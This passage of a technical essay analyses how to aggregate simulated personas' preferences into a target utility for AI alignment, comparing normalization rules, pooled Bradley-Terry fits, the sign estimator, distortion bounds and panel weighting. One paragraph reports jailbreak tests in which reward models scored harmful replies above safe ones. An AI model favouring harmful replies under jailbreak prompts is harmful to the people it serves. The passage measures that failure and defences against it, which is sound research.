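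Both theorems require a long list of outcomes. Peitler and Schlag's proofs apply to n people only if there are at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes, and they show that other rules satisfy the same axioms when there are fewer than 2n + 1. With 373 outcomes, the axioms therefore don't single out relative utilitarianism for a panel of 200 personas, because the proofs would require 404. Börgers and Choo require more than six outcomes per person, so a list of 373 limits the panel to 62 personas.

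### How the list of outcomes changes the weights

Range normalization over the whole list avoids cycles, but it makes each persona's weight depend on its best and worst outcomes. The list in *Utility Engineering* includes an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Suppose the developer adds such an outcome, D, to the ten-persona panel's list, and every persona ranks it last.

| Type | Number of personas | Utility of D | Range without D | Range with D |
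|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 1 | −20 | 20 | 40 |

Range normalization now divides P's utilities by 2 instead of 1, Q's by 5 instead of 1, and R's by 40 instead of 20. A's mean becomes 0.89, B's 0.80 and C's 0.67, so A wins instead of B, even though no persona has changed its mind about A, B or C. The Q personas lose the most influence over those outcomes because they dread the asteroid the most.

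Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this sort of reversal is a drawback of the rule. The usual reply is to fix the list in advance and include the extremes, so that later additions change nothing. That works in theory, but the utilities of extreme outcomes are the hardest to measure. A persona will choose almost anything over an asteroid strike, so its pairwise choices reveal little about how bad it thinks the strike would be. Yet this poorly measured utility would help set the persona's weight on every other question.

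Variance normalization depends less on a single extreme in a long list, but it is sensitive to duplicates. If we add an outcome that everyone considers exactly as good as B to the original list of A, B and C, the P personas' standard deviation falls from 0.41 to 0.35, while the Q personas' stays at 0.41. This gives P's utilities more weight, so A overtakes B and leads by 0.11. Under range normalization, the copy would not change the result.

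### Equal say and single-minded personas

Giving everyone the same range can still give them very unequal influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses this mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, a problem with the same mathematical form. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to an absolutist theory that only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Range normalization makes a single lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

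An absolutist persona would put half the outcomes at 1 and half at 0, so the two outcomes being compared would differ by 1 in about half of all questions. Most personas have a gap that large only between their best and worst outcomes.

The paper argues that variance normalization comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. A persona whose rescaled utilities were all the same would have no influence, so we can measure a persona's say by how far its utilities are from being all the same. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation, which leads to variance normalization. If we use only the largest deviation, we get range normalization instead. A second argument draws on the study of voting power. A tiny increase in any persona's weight should improve the expected result by the same amount, judged by that persona's own standards. Only variance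 normalization achieves this.

Variance normalization has the opposite difficulty with personas that care about one thing. Suppose one persona cares about a single outcome out of 373 and is indifferent among the rest, while another's utilities are evenly spaced. After normalization, the first has a gap of 19 between its favourite and everything else, while the second has a gap of only 3.5 between its best and worst outcomes. On that one issue, the single-minded persona outweighs five personas of the second kind. Supporters of the method can reply that the single-minded persona has no say on anything else, which seems fair if the issue is a disease that affects its family. It seems much less so if the persona's one concern is to harm a group it dislikes.

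Both methods also inflate mild preferences. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which the only options are small gambles over $1. Range normalization then treats the dollar as equally important to a rich person and a poor one. A broad list of outcomes reduces this problem, because the rich person's range then includes things that matter more than a dollar. But a persona that is nearly indifferent to the whole list still gets as much weight as one that cares deeply, while a persona that is exactly indifferent gets none. The nearly indifferent persona's small preferences may be mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies.

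Fleurbaey and Zuber report that some defenders reply that the method treats people's best outcomes as equal out of fairness, without assuming that those outcomes are equally good for them, much as elections give one vote each to people with strong and weak opinions. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the reason for using utilities, because the method then records how a persona's concern is spread over the outcomes but not how much the persona cares overall.

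Personas can also still exaggerate. Suppose the P personas report a utility of 0 for B instead of 0.5 because their prompt makes them sound more partisan. Under range normalization, B's mean falls from 0.605 to 0.305 and A wins. P's gap between A and C stays at 1, so P loses no influence over that contest. Under variance normalization, P's gap between A and B grows from 1.22 to 2.12, but its gap between A and C shrinks from 2.45 to 2.12. That loss of influence discourages exaggeration but doesn't prevent it, and A wins under this rule too. Since a persona's exaggeration comes from its prompt, testing several wordings is probably a better safeguard than choosing a rule that resists strategic reporting.

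### Measuring intensity directly

Instead of rescaling the answers to pairwise questions, a developer could ask personas how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. The most established method is to ask about lotteries, and there is some evidence that language models handle these sensibly. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models become more capable, the utility they assign to a lottery comes closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The models answered as themselves, so they may do worse when answering as personas. Even with perfect answers, the developer would learn only the relative spacing of each persona's utilities. They could learn that R places B a twentieth of the way from A to C, but not whether R's whole range is wider than P's.

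Money could serve as a common unit, since everyone can say what they would pay, but it would give rich personas more weight because they would pay more for almost anything. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price raises total consumer surplus, the amount consumers would have paid beyond the price, from $71,250 to $82,500. If the two groups are equally large, range normalization favours separate prices, because the single price cuts students' surplus by three quarters and raises adults' surplus by less than a third.

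Measuring intensity in time instead of money can change who gains more. Suppose Ann would pay $3 for an extra hour of free time, Bob would pay 50 cents, and we can give either Ann an hour or Bob $2. Ann gains more in money ($3 against $2), but Bob gains more in time (four hours against one). Peitler and Schlag use the same numbers, for two unnamed goods, to prove that the person favoured can depend on which good is used to add up gains.

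Exchange rates within a single utility avoid this problem. When Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another, the unit cancelled out. To combine rates from several models, they sometimes took a geometric mean, which gives the same result whichever good comes first. If one persona would trade one horse for ten kayaks and another would trade ten horses for one kayak, the geometric mean is one for one. The ordinary mean is about five kayaks per horse or about five horses per kayak, depending on which good comes first. A developer could combine personas' trade-offs with a geometric mean without comparing their utilities. But every persona would then have equal influence over the exchange rate between horses and kayaks, even if it cared about neither.

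It is easier to ask each persona to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each outcome matters to it. Researchers who use life satisfaction surveys treat such ratings as comparable between people, which Fleurbaey and Zuber consider far from obvious. Because one model simulates all the personas, they may at least use the scale in the same way. But the ratings would then reflect the model's assumptions about which kinds of people feel strongly, so the developer should check them against real people's ratings.

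The developer could also ask the model directly whether it would rather be persona P in outcome A or persona R in outcome C. This is close to Harsanyi's thought experiment about an impartial observer, and a model that has read every profile can at least attempt it. But the model might not be impartial, since GPT-4o's choices implied very different values for lives in different countries.

Response times help measure how strongly people prefer an option, because people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. They make little sense for a persona that replies with a single letter, because the model does about the same amount of computation whether the choice is easy or hard. Models that reason before answering vary in how much they write, but a long chain of reasoning may only mean that the question was complicated.

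Combining lotteries with a shared anchor seems to be the most promising method for a panel. The developer could ask each persona what risk of losing a year of its own healthy life it would accept to bring about an outcome. The answers would measure every outcome in healthy years, which most people value and whose value depends much less on wealth than money's does. Treating a healthy year as equally valuable to everyone is a moral assumption, but it is easier to defend than treating everyone's best outcome as equally valuable. The method would still give selfless personas more influence over public outcomes, because they would accept greater risks to bring those outcomes about. A developer should therefore also calculate the target with range and variance normalization, and treat any pair of outcomes whose order changes between methods as unsettled.

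## One utility fit for everyone or one for each persona

Rescaling requires a separate utility for each persona, which takes many answers from each. Pooling all the votes to fit one random utility model takes fewer answers, and developers usually do this when they train chatbots on people's comparisons. But the pooled fit does not in general recover the panel's mean utility. If it did, nobody would need to fit personas separately or put them on a common scale.

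### A pooled fit ranks outcomes by Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda scores. The proof is short. Let s(x, y) be the share of the panel that prefers x to y. Raising the fitted utility u(x) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the model's predicted wins for x minus its actual wins. At the best fit this difference must be zero, so for every outcome x

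sum of s(x, y) over all y = sum of 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))) over all y

If we count x's comparison with itself as half a win on both sides, the left side is x's Borda score. The right side is the number of wins the model predicts for an outcome with utility u(x) against the whole list, and it increases with u(x). An outcome with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted utility.

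In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

For the ten-persona panel, solving the equation gives utilities of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that 46% of the panel prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. It also ranks C last, though C has by far the highest raw mean.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects first round the vote shares to majority labels. Each s(x, y) is then 0 or 1, so the left side of the same equation counts the contests that x wins. This produces the Copeland rule, which puts A ahead of B. Because A wins every contest, no finite utility can fit its results exactly, so the developer also has to penalize large utilities, but the penalty doesn't change the order.

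The theorem assumes that the panel compares every pair equally often, or at least that the developer draws the two outcomes in each question independently. Otherwise the choice of questions can determine which outcome wins. In the ten-persona panel, B leads A only because it does well against C. If the developer asks about A and B more than 1.5 times as often as about each of the other pairs, A takes the lead. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) argues that this could distort its ranking.

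### When the pooled fit departs from the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if voters always choose the outcome they prefer, an outcome's Borda score is its average percentile in the voters' own rankings, whereas mean utility averages the utilities themselves. The pooled fit therefore treats every persona's utilities as evenly spaced. R's utilities of 0, 1 and 20 count the same as 0, 10 and 20 would. They also count the same as P's would if P ranked the outcomes in R's order.

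A pooled fit protects the panel from personas with inflated numbers, but it hides differences in how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority can't work out how to afford college without that information. A chatbot trained on a pooled fit learns to leave it out.

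*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a simple numerical example in which 70% of people assign an option a utility of +1 relative to the status quo, and 30% assign it −M. Everyone answers noisily, following the Bradley-Terry formula.

| M | Mean utility of the option | Share voting for it | Utility in the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
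| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

The pooled fit favours the option no matter how large M is. The opponents' influence has levelled off by the time M reaches 10, but the mean keeps falling as M grows.

The option wins only narrowly in this example. If its supporters' utility were below about 0.92 and M were large, it would get less than half the vote. Without noise, it would win 70%.

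Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled fit can go wrong even when the majority and the mean agree, and a small change to the ten-persona panel shows why. Suppose the six P personas give B a utility of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and R's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 0.05 and 1. The means are then 0.60 for A, 0.365 for B and 0.25 for C, so they rank the outcomes A, B, C, just as the majorities do. No persona's vote has changed, so the pooled fit still puts B first.

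The pooled fit ranks outcomes in the same order as their mean utilities if each person's utility for an outcome is the mean plus a random deviation, and these deviations are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every outcome. These assumptions describe careless mistakes reasonably well but a political panel poorly. People disagree far more about a national carbon tax than about a cure for cancer, and someone's view of the tax helps predict their view of other policies.

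Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of the problem in real data. Half of the comparisons in an Anthropic dataset record which of two replies was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. The team tested three models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model fitted to the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for the model fitted to both.

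Their remedy is to fit a distribution of utilities for each reply instead of a single number. One version gives each reply its own mean and variance, which is the same as the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to outcomes. A wide distribution is a sign that people disagree about the reply. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced the jailbreak rate to 20% with this version and to 13% with one that allows other shapes. Scoring by the mean gave 30% and 32% respectively, worse than the ordinary fit, so the improvement came from avoiding disputed replies. Avoiding them is sensible when the dispute is about harm, but a panel that used the same rule for outcomes would mark down every policy that a minority strongly disliked, however much it benefited everyone else.

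### How pooling discounts firm preferences

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for how much each person counts in a pooled fit. Suppose a few measurable features describe every outcome, such as its effects on income and equality, and each persona's utility is a weighted sum of these features. If the differences between the compared outcomes follow a bell curve, the pooled fit's feature weights are proportional to

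w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + wₙβₙ

where β₁ is the first persona's list of feature weights, and w₁ is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, p being the probability that the persona picks the first outcome. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for a persona that is 90% sure, and 0.01 for one that is 99% sure. An equal-weighted mean would give everyone the same w, whereas the pooled fit gives less to anyone with firm preferences.

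Personas with stronger preferences have more influence on the pooled fit, but much less than in proportion to their strength. As a persona's preferences grow stronger, w falls and β rises at nearly the same rate, so their product levels off. If two personas have the same tastes but typical utility gaps of 1 and 10, the second has about 1.9 times as much influence as the first, and raising its gap to 100 adds almost nothing. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that, in the limit, people with the strongest preferences have no influence on the fit.

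This could be an advantage for a panel of personas, whose consistency partly reflects technical settings. But the limit also applies to a persona that really has more at stake.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose an alternative that still pools the votes. Their sign estimator selects the utility that agrees with as many votes as possible, where agreeing means giving the chosen outcome a higher value, regardless of the size of the gap. If every outcome can have any utility, this amounts to the Kemeny rule. On the ten-persona panel, it would return the ranking A, B, C.

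The claim that counting votes can recover a mean utility better than a method that produces utilities rests on an assumption of symmetry. For every persona whose utilities lie above the mean by some amounts, there must be another whose utilities lie below it by the same amounts. Suppose the mean utility gap between x and y is t, and two such personas have gaps of t + d and t − d. Under Bradley-Terry, their probabilities of choosing x add up to more than 1 exactly when t is positive. With t = 0.5 and d = 3, for example, the probabilities are 97% and 8%, which average 52%. The majority therefore always prefers the outcome with the higher mean utility. A panel with true Condorcet cycles can't be symmetric, because majority preferences in a symmetric panel follow the order of the means.

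Ordinary pooling can fail even when the panel is symmetric. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, half the people give two features weights of 2 and −1, and the other half give them 0 and 1. If the features are income and equality, the average weights are 1 for income and 0 for equality. But the pooled fit discounts the first group because its preferences are firmer, so the fitted utility gives equality about a quarter of the weight it gives income. More votes wouldn't correct this error, but the sign estimator avoids it.

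The sign estimator doesn't help with the 70–30 panel. When M is 10, the mean is −2.3, with 70% of people 3.3 above it and 30% 7.7 below, so the panel is far from symmetric. A small majority of votes favours the option, and the sign estimator follows that majority just as the pooled fit does. The symmetry assumption rules out the case that motivated the complaint, in which a minority cares much more than the majority.

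Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. They took 200 personas from a set of more than 2,500 "digital twins", each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. They chose half of the 200 to cover the variety in the set and the rest at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the personas, each of which compared 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies. The team recorded the probabilities the model assigned to answering "1" or "2" instead of sampling its answers. On a question about how to deal with a mean boss, one persona had an 85% probability of preferring the first reply, while another had exactly 50%.

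They then fitted a utility for each persona from 2,880 text features taken from the last layer of another language model, gpt-oss-20b. They treated the average of the 200 utilities as the true answer. They simulated noisy votes from these utilities, pooled them, and checked how well each method recovered the average. They measured the angle between the estimated and true feature weights, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation. They also measured how often the estimated and true utilities disagreed about which reply was better.

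| Variance of the personas' utilities | Angle, pooled fit | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, pooled fit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times larger | 66° | 43° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times larger | 71° | 47° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times larger | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator reduced the angle by about a third. Aouad and colleagues also report a 40% reduction in disagreement, from roughly 13% to under 8%, but the figures in the table's first row work out to a 29% reduction. The utilities weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its symmetry assumption. It reduced disagreement the most when the personas differed most.

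The 63-degree angle makes the error look larger than it was in practice. If the questions had varied equally in every direction, that angle would have produced disagreement on 35% of them. The actual rate was lower, so most of the error must concern features that rarely decide a comparison. The personas were also fairly alike. On a typical question, two of them differed by only 10 percentage points in their probability of choosing the first reply. A panel judging carbon taxes and wars would probably be more divided and less symmetric.

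Aouad and colleagues also tried a compromise between pooling everyone and fitting each persona separately. It assigns each simulated voter to the group whose utility best predicts that voter's answers, refits each group's utility, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then averages the groups' utilities, weighted by group size. With two groups it beat the ordinary pooled fit, but with three or five its performance declined. They suggest that the groups may have become too small or that the search may have ended at a poor solution. The sign estimator did better than all three versions, even though it didn't use information about who had cast which vote.

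However, the clustering method had little data on each simulated voter, who answered only five questions. A developer with a panel of personas can ask each one hundreds of questions. The experiment also uses the raw mean of the fitted utilities as the ground truth, so personas that GPT-4o-mini played confidently had larger utilities and more weight in the mean. The experiment shows that the sign estimator recovers this particular average well.

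Like the Kemeny rule, the method is limited for utility editing because it fixes only the order of the outcomes if each has its own free utility. The gaps between outcomes can be recovered if utility depends on a limited set of features, but finding the best fit is then hard, and Aouad and colleagues approximate it with a smooth function that they gradually sharpen. Their guarantee also improves slowly, since halving the error takes about eight times as many votes.

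### What one answer per persona can't reveal

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method of pooling can recover the mean in every case, even with just two people, two options and unlimited votes. Suppose each person casts half the votes anonymously, and x gets 60%. Both might prefer x by 0.41, which makes the mean 0.41. Or one might prefer x by 6.9 and the other y by 1.4, for a mean of about 2.8. The first person's preference for x can grow without limit while the vote share stays at 60%, and the mean grows with it. Any algorithm must give the same answer in all these cases because the votes are the same, so its error can be arbitrarily large.

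The cause is the S-shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. If the probability of choosing x rose linearly with the utility gap, counting votes would be enough to recover the mean gap.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much this ignorance can lower mean utility. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest mean utility any outcome offers to the mean utility of the outcome the rule picks. A perfect rule has a distortion of 1. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with these utilities multiplied by a constant, β. A higher β means more consistent choices. When β is about 4.6, a person picks an outcome with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons.

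When each person answers one question and the list of outcomes is long, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. The proof uses a panel that looks indifferent. Suppose 2.3% of people give A a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 97.7% give A a utility of 0 and everything else 0.01. With β at 4.6, the few devoted supporters exactly balance the many people who slightly prefer something else, so every comparison splits 50–50. The votes give no hint that A is special, yet its mean utility is 2.34 times that of any other outcome.

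Maximal lotteries, and the Nash learning that approximates them, achieve the best possible guarantee, D. The Borda rule, and therefore the pooled fit, does worse, with a distortion always above D and at most D². For large β, its distortion is at least about β, which is twice D. At β = 4.6, the formulas give a distortion between 3.1 and 5.5. All these guarantees worsen as people answer more consistently, because votes show how strong a preference is only through inconsistency in the answers.

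The gap widens when training also penalizes drifting from the original model. A pooled fit is less accurate on pairs that people rarely compared, and the penalty can force the model to choose between those options. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of the standard method can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. These are worst-case results, so we can't infer from them how a typical panel would fare.

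A second answer from each person helps only if the method keeps track of who gave it. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to any rule under which an option that loses every contest gets at most an equal share of the probability. Both the Borda rule and maximal lotteries meet this condition. A rule that used pairs of answers from the same person could do better. In the panel that looks indifferent, someone who chooses A over B is slightly more likely to choose A over C. About 25.6% of people would do both, compared with 25% if everyone were truly indifferent. Detecting this difference reliably would take more than 20,000 people.

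Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, if utilities depend on known features in a simple way and some mild conditions hold. A developer could then calculate the mean or any other summary of the panel's welfare. Asking people to pick the best of three options can also work, under different assumptions.

These results apply to anonymous people who each answer very few questions. A developer who creates the personas knows which one is answering and can keep asking it questions. With enough answers from one persona, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit recovers its utilities, apart from an added constant that doesn't matter, and the impossibility result no longer applies. *Utility Engineering* lost this advantage by drawing new citizens for every question.

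The additional questions should cover different outcomes. Repeating one question shows who is hesitant, but in the 70–30 panel the opponents would say no nearly every time whether M was 10 or 100. Measuring a large gap requires outcomes that lie in between. A gap of 10 predicts the same answer more than 99.99% of the time, but if intermediate outcomes split it into five gaps of 2, each predicts an 88% preference, which a few dozen answers can estimate roughly. A long and varied list of outcomes provides these intermediate steps automatically.

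### Near-duplicates and restricted models

Pooled fits have two further faults, which can occur even when nobody cares about intensity. One is that adding a reworded copy of an outcome can change the result. Suppose the developer adds near-copies of A to the ten-persona panel's list, and the panel splits evenly between any two versions of the same outcome. One copy brings A level with B, and a second puts A ahead. Adding two copies of B instead also puts A ahead, because B's average now includes even splits with its own copies, while A gains more 60–40 wins. Copies of C widen B's lead.

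A developer can easily add near-copies of an option by accident, such as by listing several sums of money or several sizes of the same tax. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit isn't robust to near-copies, and designed a weighted version that is. It weights each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other listed option. Three versions of A then share roughly the weight that A had alone, so B keeps its lead. In a case study where language models judged answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the weighted fit much less than the standard one.

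The remedy depends on a good measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and assume that people value nearby options almost equally. That assumption is plausible for two paraphrases of a chatbot's reply but riskier for outcomes, since "global poverty falls by 10%" and "global poverty rises by 10%" share nearly all their words. Halpern and colleagues observe that the designer no longer has to detect duplicates but must decide when two options count as close.

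A pooled fit can also reverse a preference that everyone shares if the model calculates utility from a limited number of features, as it must to judge outcomes that nobody has compared. This can't happen when each outcome has its own free utility parameter, because an outcome that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that linear models fitted with any of the usual loss functions, including Bradley-Terry's, can reverse unanimous preferences. These models can also contradict majority preferences even when those form a consistent ranking.

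An example with two features shows how. Six of ten personas want lower taxes and four want higher ones. All ten want cleaner air, but they care more about taxes. The developer asks three questions:

| Change from the status quo | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Taxes fall by 10 units | 60% |
| Taxes fall by 1 unit and the air gets 1 unit dirtier | 60% |
| The air gets 0.1 units cleaner | 100% |

To match the first answer, the fit gives a 10-unit tax cut a utility of about 0.4, so a 1-unit cut gets only 0.04. That is too little to explain why 60% still accept the second change, so the fit makes up the difference by giving dirty air positive utility. The unanimous third answer is evidence for the opposite, but the change in air quality is so small that this answer has little effect on the loss. The best fit gives a unit of clean air a utility of −0.16, although all ten personas want it.

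Asking about a full unit of cleaner air would correct the sign here, but in general the developer may not know which question is missing. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extends the result from linear models to richer ones, so using a neural network doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the 2024 paper obtained its guarantees by adapting a voting rule to the linear model instead of minimizing a loss. Fitting a separate utility to each persona also helps, because if every persona's utility puts clean air above dirty air, any average with positive weights does too.

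### The cost of separate fits

The obvious drawback of fitting a utility for each persona is the number of queries. Aouad and colleagues needed about 8.8 million probabilities for 200 personas, because each persona judged all 43,834 pairs. Reading the probabilities directly made this feasible, since one query then gives as much information as many sampled answers. This works less well for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning has usually determined the choice before the model writes its final letter, so the developer has to sample the whole answer several times to see how much it varies.

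Halpern and colleagues consider a separate model for each user infeasible when users provide little data. The usual solution is to assume that everyone's utility is a mixture of a few common components, and to estimate each person's mixture from a handful of answers. Personas can answer as many questions as the developer can pay for, so sharing components saves money but isn't necessary. A persona whose views don't fit the common components will also look more ordinary than it is.

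Noise is a subtler problem with separate fits. Random errors in 200 separate utilities mostly cancel in the average, but systematic errors don't. Suppose a persona answers the same question 20 times and says no each time. This would happen 38% of the time with a utility gap of 3 and almost always with a gap of 30, so the answers barely distinguish the two. Most fitting methods penalize large utilities, which pulls both estimates toward a moderate value. With too few answers per persona, separate fits therefore understate strong preferences much as pooling does, at far greater expense.

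The main drawback of separate fits is that they bring back the need for a common scale. A pooled fit handles this implicitly, by limiting how much any persona's strength of feeling can count. A developer who distrusts every measure of intensity may welcome that limit, and a pooled fit imposes it with fewer queries. If intensity should count, the developer could first fit a few dozen personas separately on a short list of outcomes, then compare the ranking by mean rescaled utility with the ranking from a pooled fit to the same answers. The pooled fit is probably good enough for the full list if the two rankings agree, but separate fits are worth the additional queries if they differ.

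## Who is in the panel and how much each persona counts

Every rule so far takes the panel as given. But adding personas of one type has the same effect as raising their weight, so whoever assembles the panel also helps decide the target. Harsanyi's theorem permits any positive weights, so it doesn't determine how much each persona should count. Enlarging the panel doesn't solve the problem either, because drawing more personas from the wrong list only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

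### Frames, quotas and weights

A sampling frame is the list or dataset from which the developer draws the panel's members. A quota fixes how many members must come from a certain group, such as 51 women in a panel of 100. If the panel's proportions are still wrong, the developer can correct them with post-stratification weights:

weight of each member of a group = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel

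*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses this formula for the people who label training data, and applies the weights by copying some people's labels more often than others'.

Suppose 140 of a panel's 200 members have university degrees (70%), compared with 35% of the population. Each of them gets a weight of 0.5, and each of the 60 without degrees gets about 2.17. The proportions are now right, but those 60 people carry 65% of the weight, so their individual quirks matter more. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same sampling error:

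effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 200² / 317, or about 126, so the correction costs more than a third of the panel.

Survey researchers accept this drawback because real people are hard to recruit. A developer can instead generate more personas without degrees. Weights are still useful if the developer includes extra members of a small group to learn its views accurately, then weights the group back down to its true share of the population. The developer can also apply weights at the end. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes an earlier system that used a separate language model for each community and weighted the models by population share, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans.

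But weights can't restore a group that the frame leaves out, because the formula would have to divide by the group's share of the panel, which is zero.

### The census design in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues took their citizen profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large annual US Census Bureau survey. Each profile gave a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. The survey doesn't ask about politics, so the team made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, whatever their other characteristics. They concluded that real census profiles make the assembly demographically representative of the United States. That is plausible for the census characteristics, but not for how those characteristics combine with party.

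The most obvious gap in a panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans is independents. In Gallup's recent polls, more than 40% of American adults call themselves independents, and a little under 30% identify with each party. Suppose 80% of Democrats, 20% of Republicans and 60% of independents favour a policy. Support is 50% in the evenly split panel, but 54% in a population with 40% independents and 30% in each party. This turns a tie into a majority, although the difference is modest, partly because most independents lean toward one party.

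The random draw also removes any connection between party and the rest of the profile. A Black persona is as likely to be a Republican as a white one, and a persona from Vermont as likely as one from Wyoming. Suppose half the population lives in cities, half belongs to each party, and 80% of city dwellers are Democrats while 80% of rural people are Republicans. Rural Republicans are then 40% of the population but only 25% of the panel, and rural Democrats are 10% of the population but also 25% of the panel. A policy that only rural Republicans support loses 15 points of support, even though the panel has the right number of rural people and of Republicans. Checking quotas for one characteristic at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. It would be better to draw whole profiles from a political survey that recorded party along with age, state and ethnicity.

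The Census Bureau samples some places more heavily than others, so its public data file gives each person a weight showing how many residents they represent. The file also includes children and non-citizens. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether they used the weights or limited the draw to adults or citizens, and either choice could matter. Slightly more than a fifth of US residents are under 18, so without an age limit, about three quarters of the six-person panels would have included at least one child. Some panels would have given a party affiliation to a child as young as four.

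Restricting the frame to adults is easy, but it isn't obviously right for a target utility. A frame copied from the electoral roll leaves out children and non-citizens because they can't vote in national elections. Yet children will live with the results of a climate policy for longer than anyone else, and non-citizens would pay a carbon tax too.

### How sensitive each rule is to the weights

Whether an error in the weights matters depends on the aggregation rule. In the ten-persona panel, type P has 60% of the weight, type Q has 30% and type R has 10%. Suppose we change P's weight and keep the ratio of Q's weight to R's at three to one.

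| Rule | Weight P needs for A to lead | Chance that A leads in a random panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 50% | 97% |
| Mean of range-normalized utilities | 60.4% | 46% |
| Pooled fit | 63.6% | 24% |
| Mean of raw utilities | 84.3% | under 0.1% |

The thresholds come from setting A's score equal to its closest rival's. Under range normalization, for example, A's mean is p, the weight of P. B's mean is 0.5p + 0.7625(1 − p), because Q and R together give B an average of 0.7625. The two means are equal when p is 60.4%. The last column assumes that P makes up 60% of the population and that the ratio of Q to R in the panel stays at three to one.

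Raising P's weight by less than half a point therefore changes the winner under range normalization, while even an error of almost ten points would not change it under majority rule. Majority rule isn't safer in general, because if P had 51% of the weight, a small error could change the majority winner, while B would win comfortably under range normalization and the pooled fit. The risk depends on how close the panel is to the threshold of the rule in use. A developer can easily check this for every important pair of outcomes, since changing the weights requires no new answers.

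### How many votes a sample needs

A developer samples questions as well as people. Each persona in *Utility Engineering* answered only one question, so the data are a sample of person-question pairs. Qiu studies this kind of data and asks how many pairs are needed before a target's agreement with the sample is a reliable guide to its agreement with the population. For questions with two answers, it is enough to have

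(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

pairs, where ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two levels of agreement, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and c is an unspecified constant. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the target is. It is the largest number of questions on which the permitted targets include every possible combination of answers.

This is an argument for fitting a utility instead of copying the votes. The 373 outcomes make 69,378 pairs. If the target can give any answer to each pair, V is 69,378. If its answers must follow a ranking, V is only 372, because rankings can produce every combination of answers only on a set of comparisons without a loop, and such a set has at most 372 comparisons. Requiring a ranking therefore cuts the number of votes in Qiu's bound by a factor of more than 180. However, no ranking can reproduce a true cycle.

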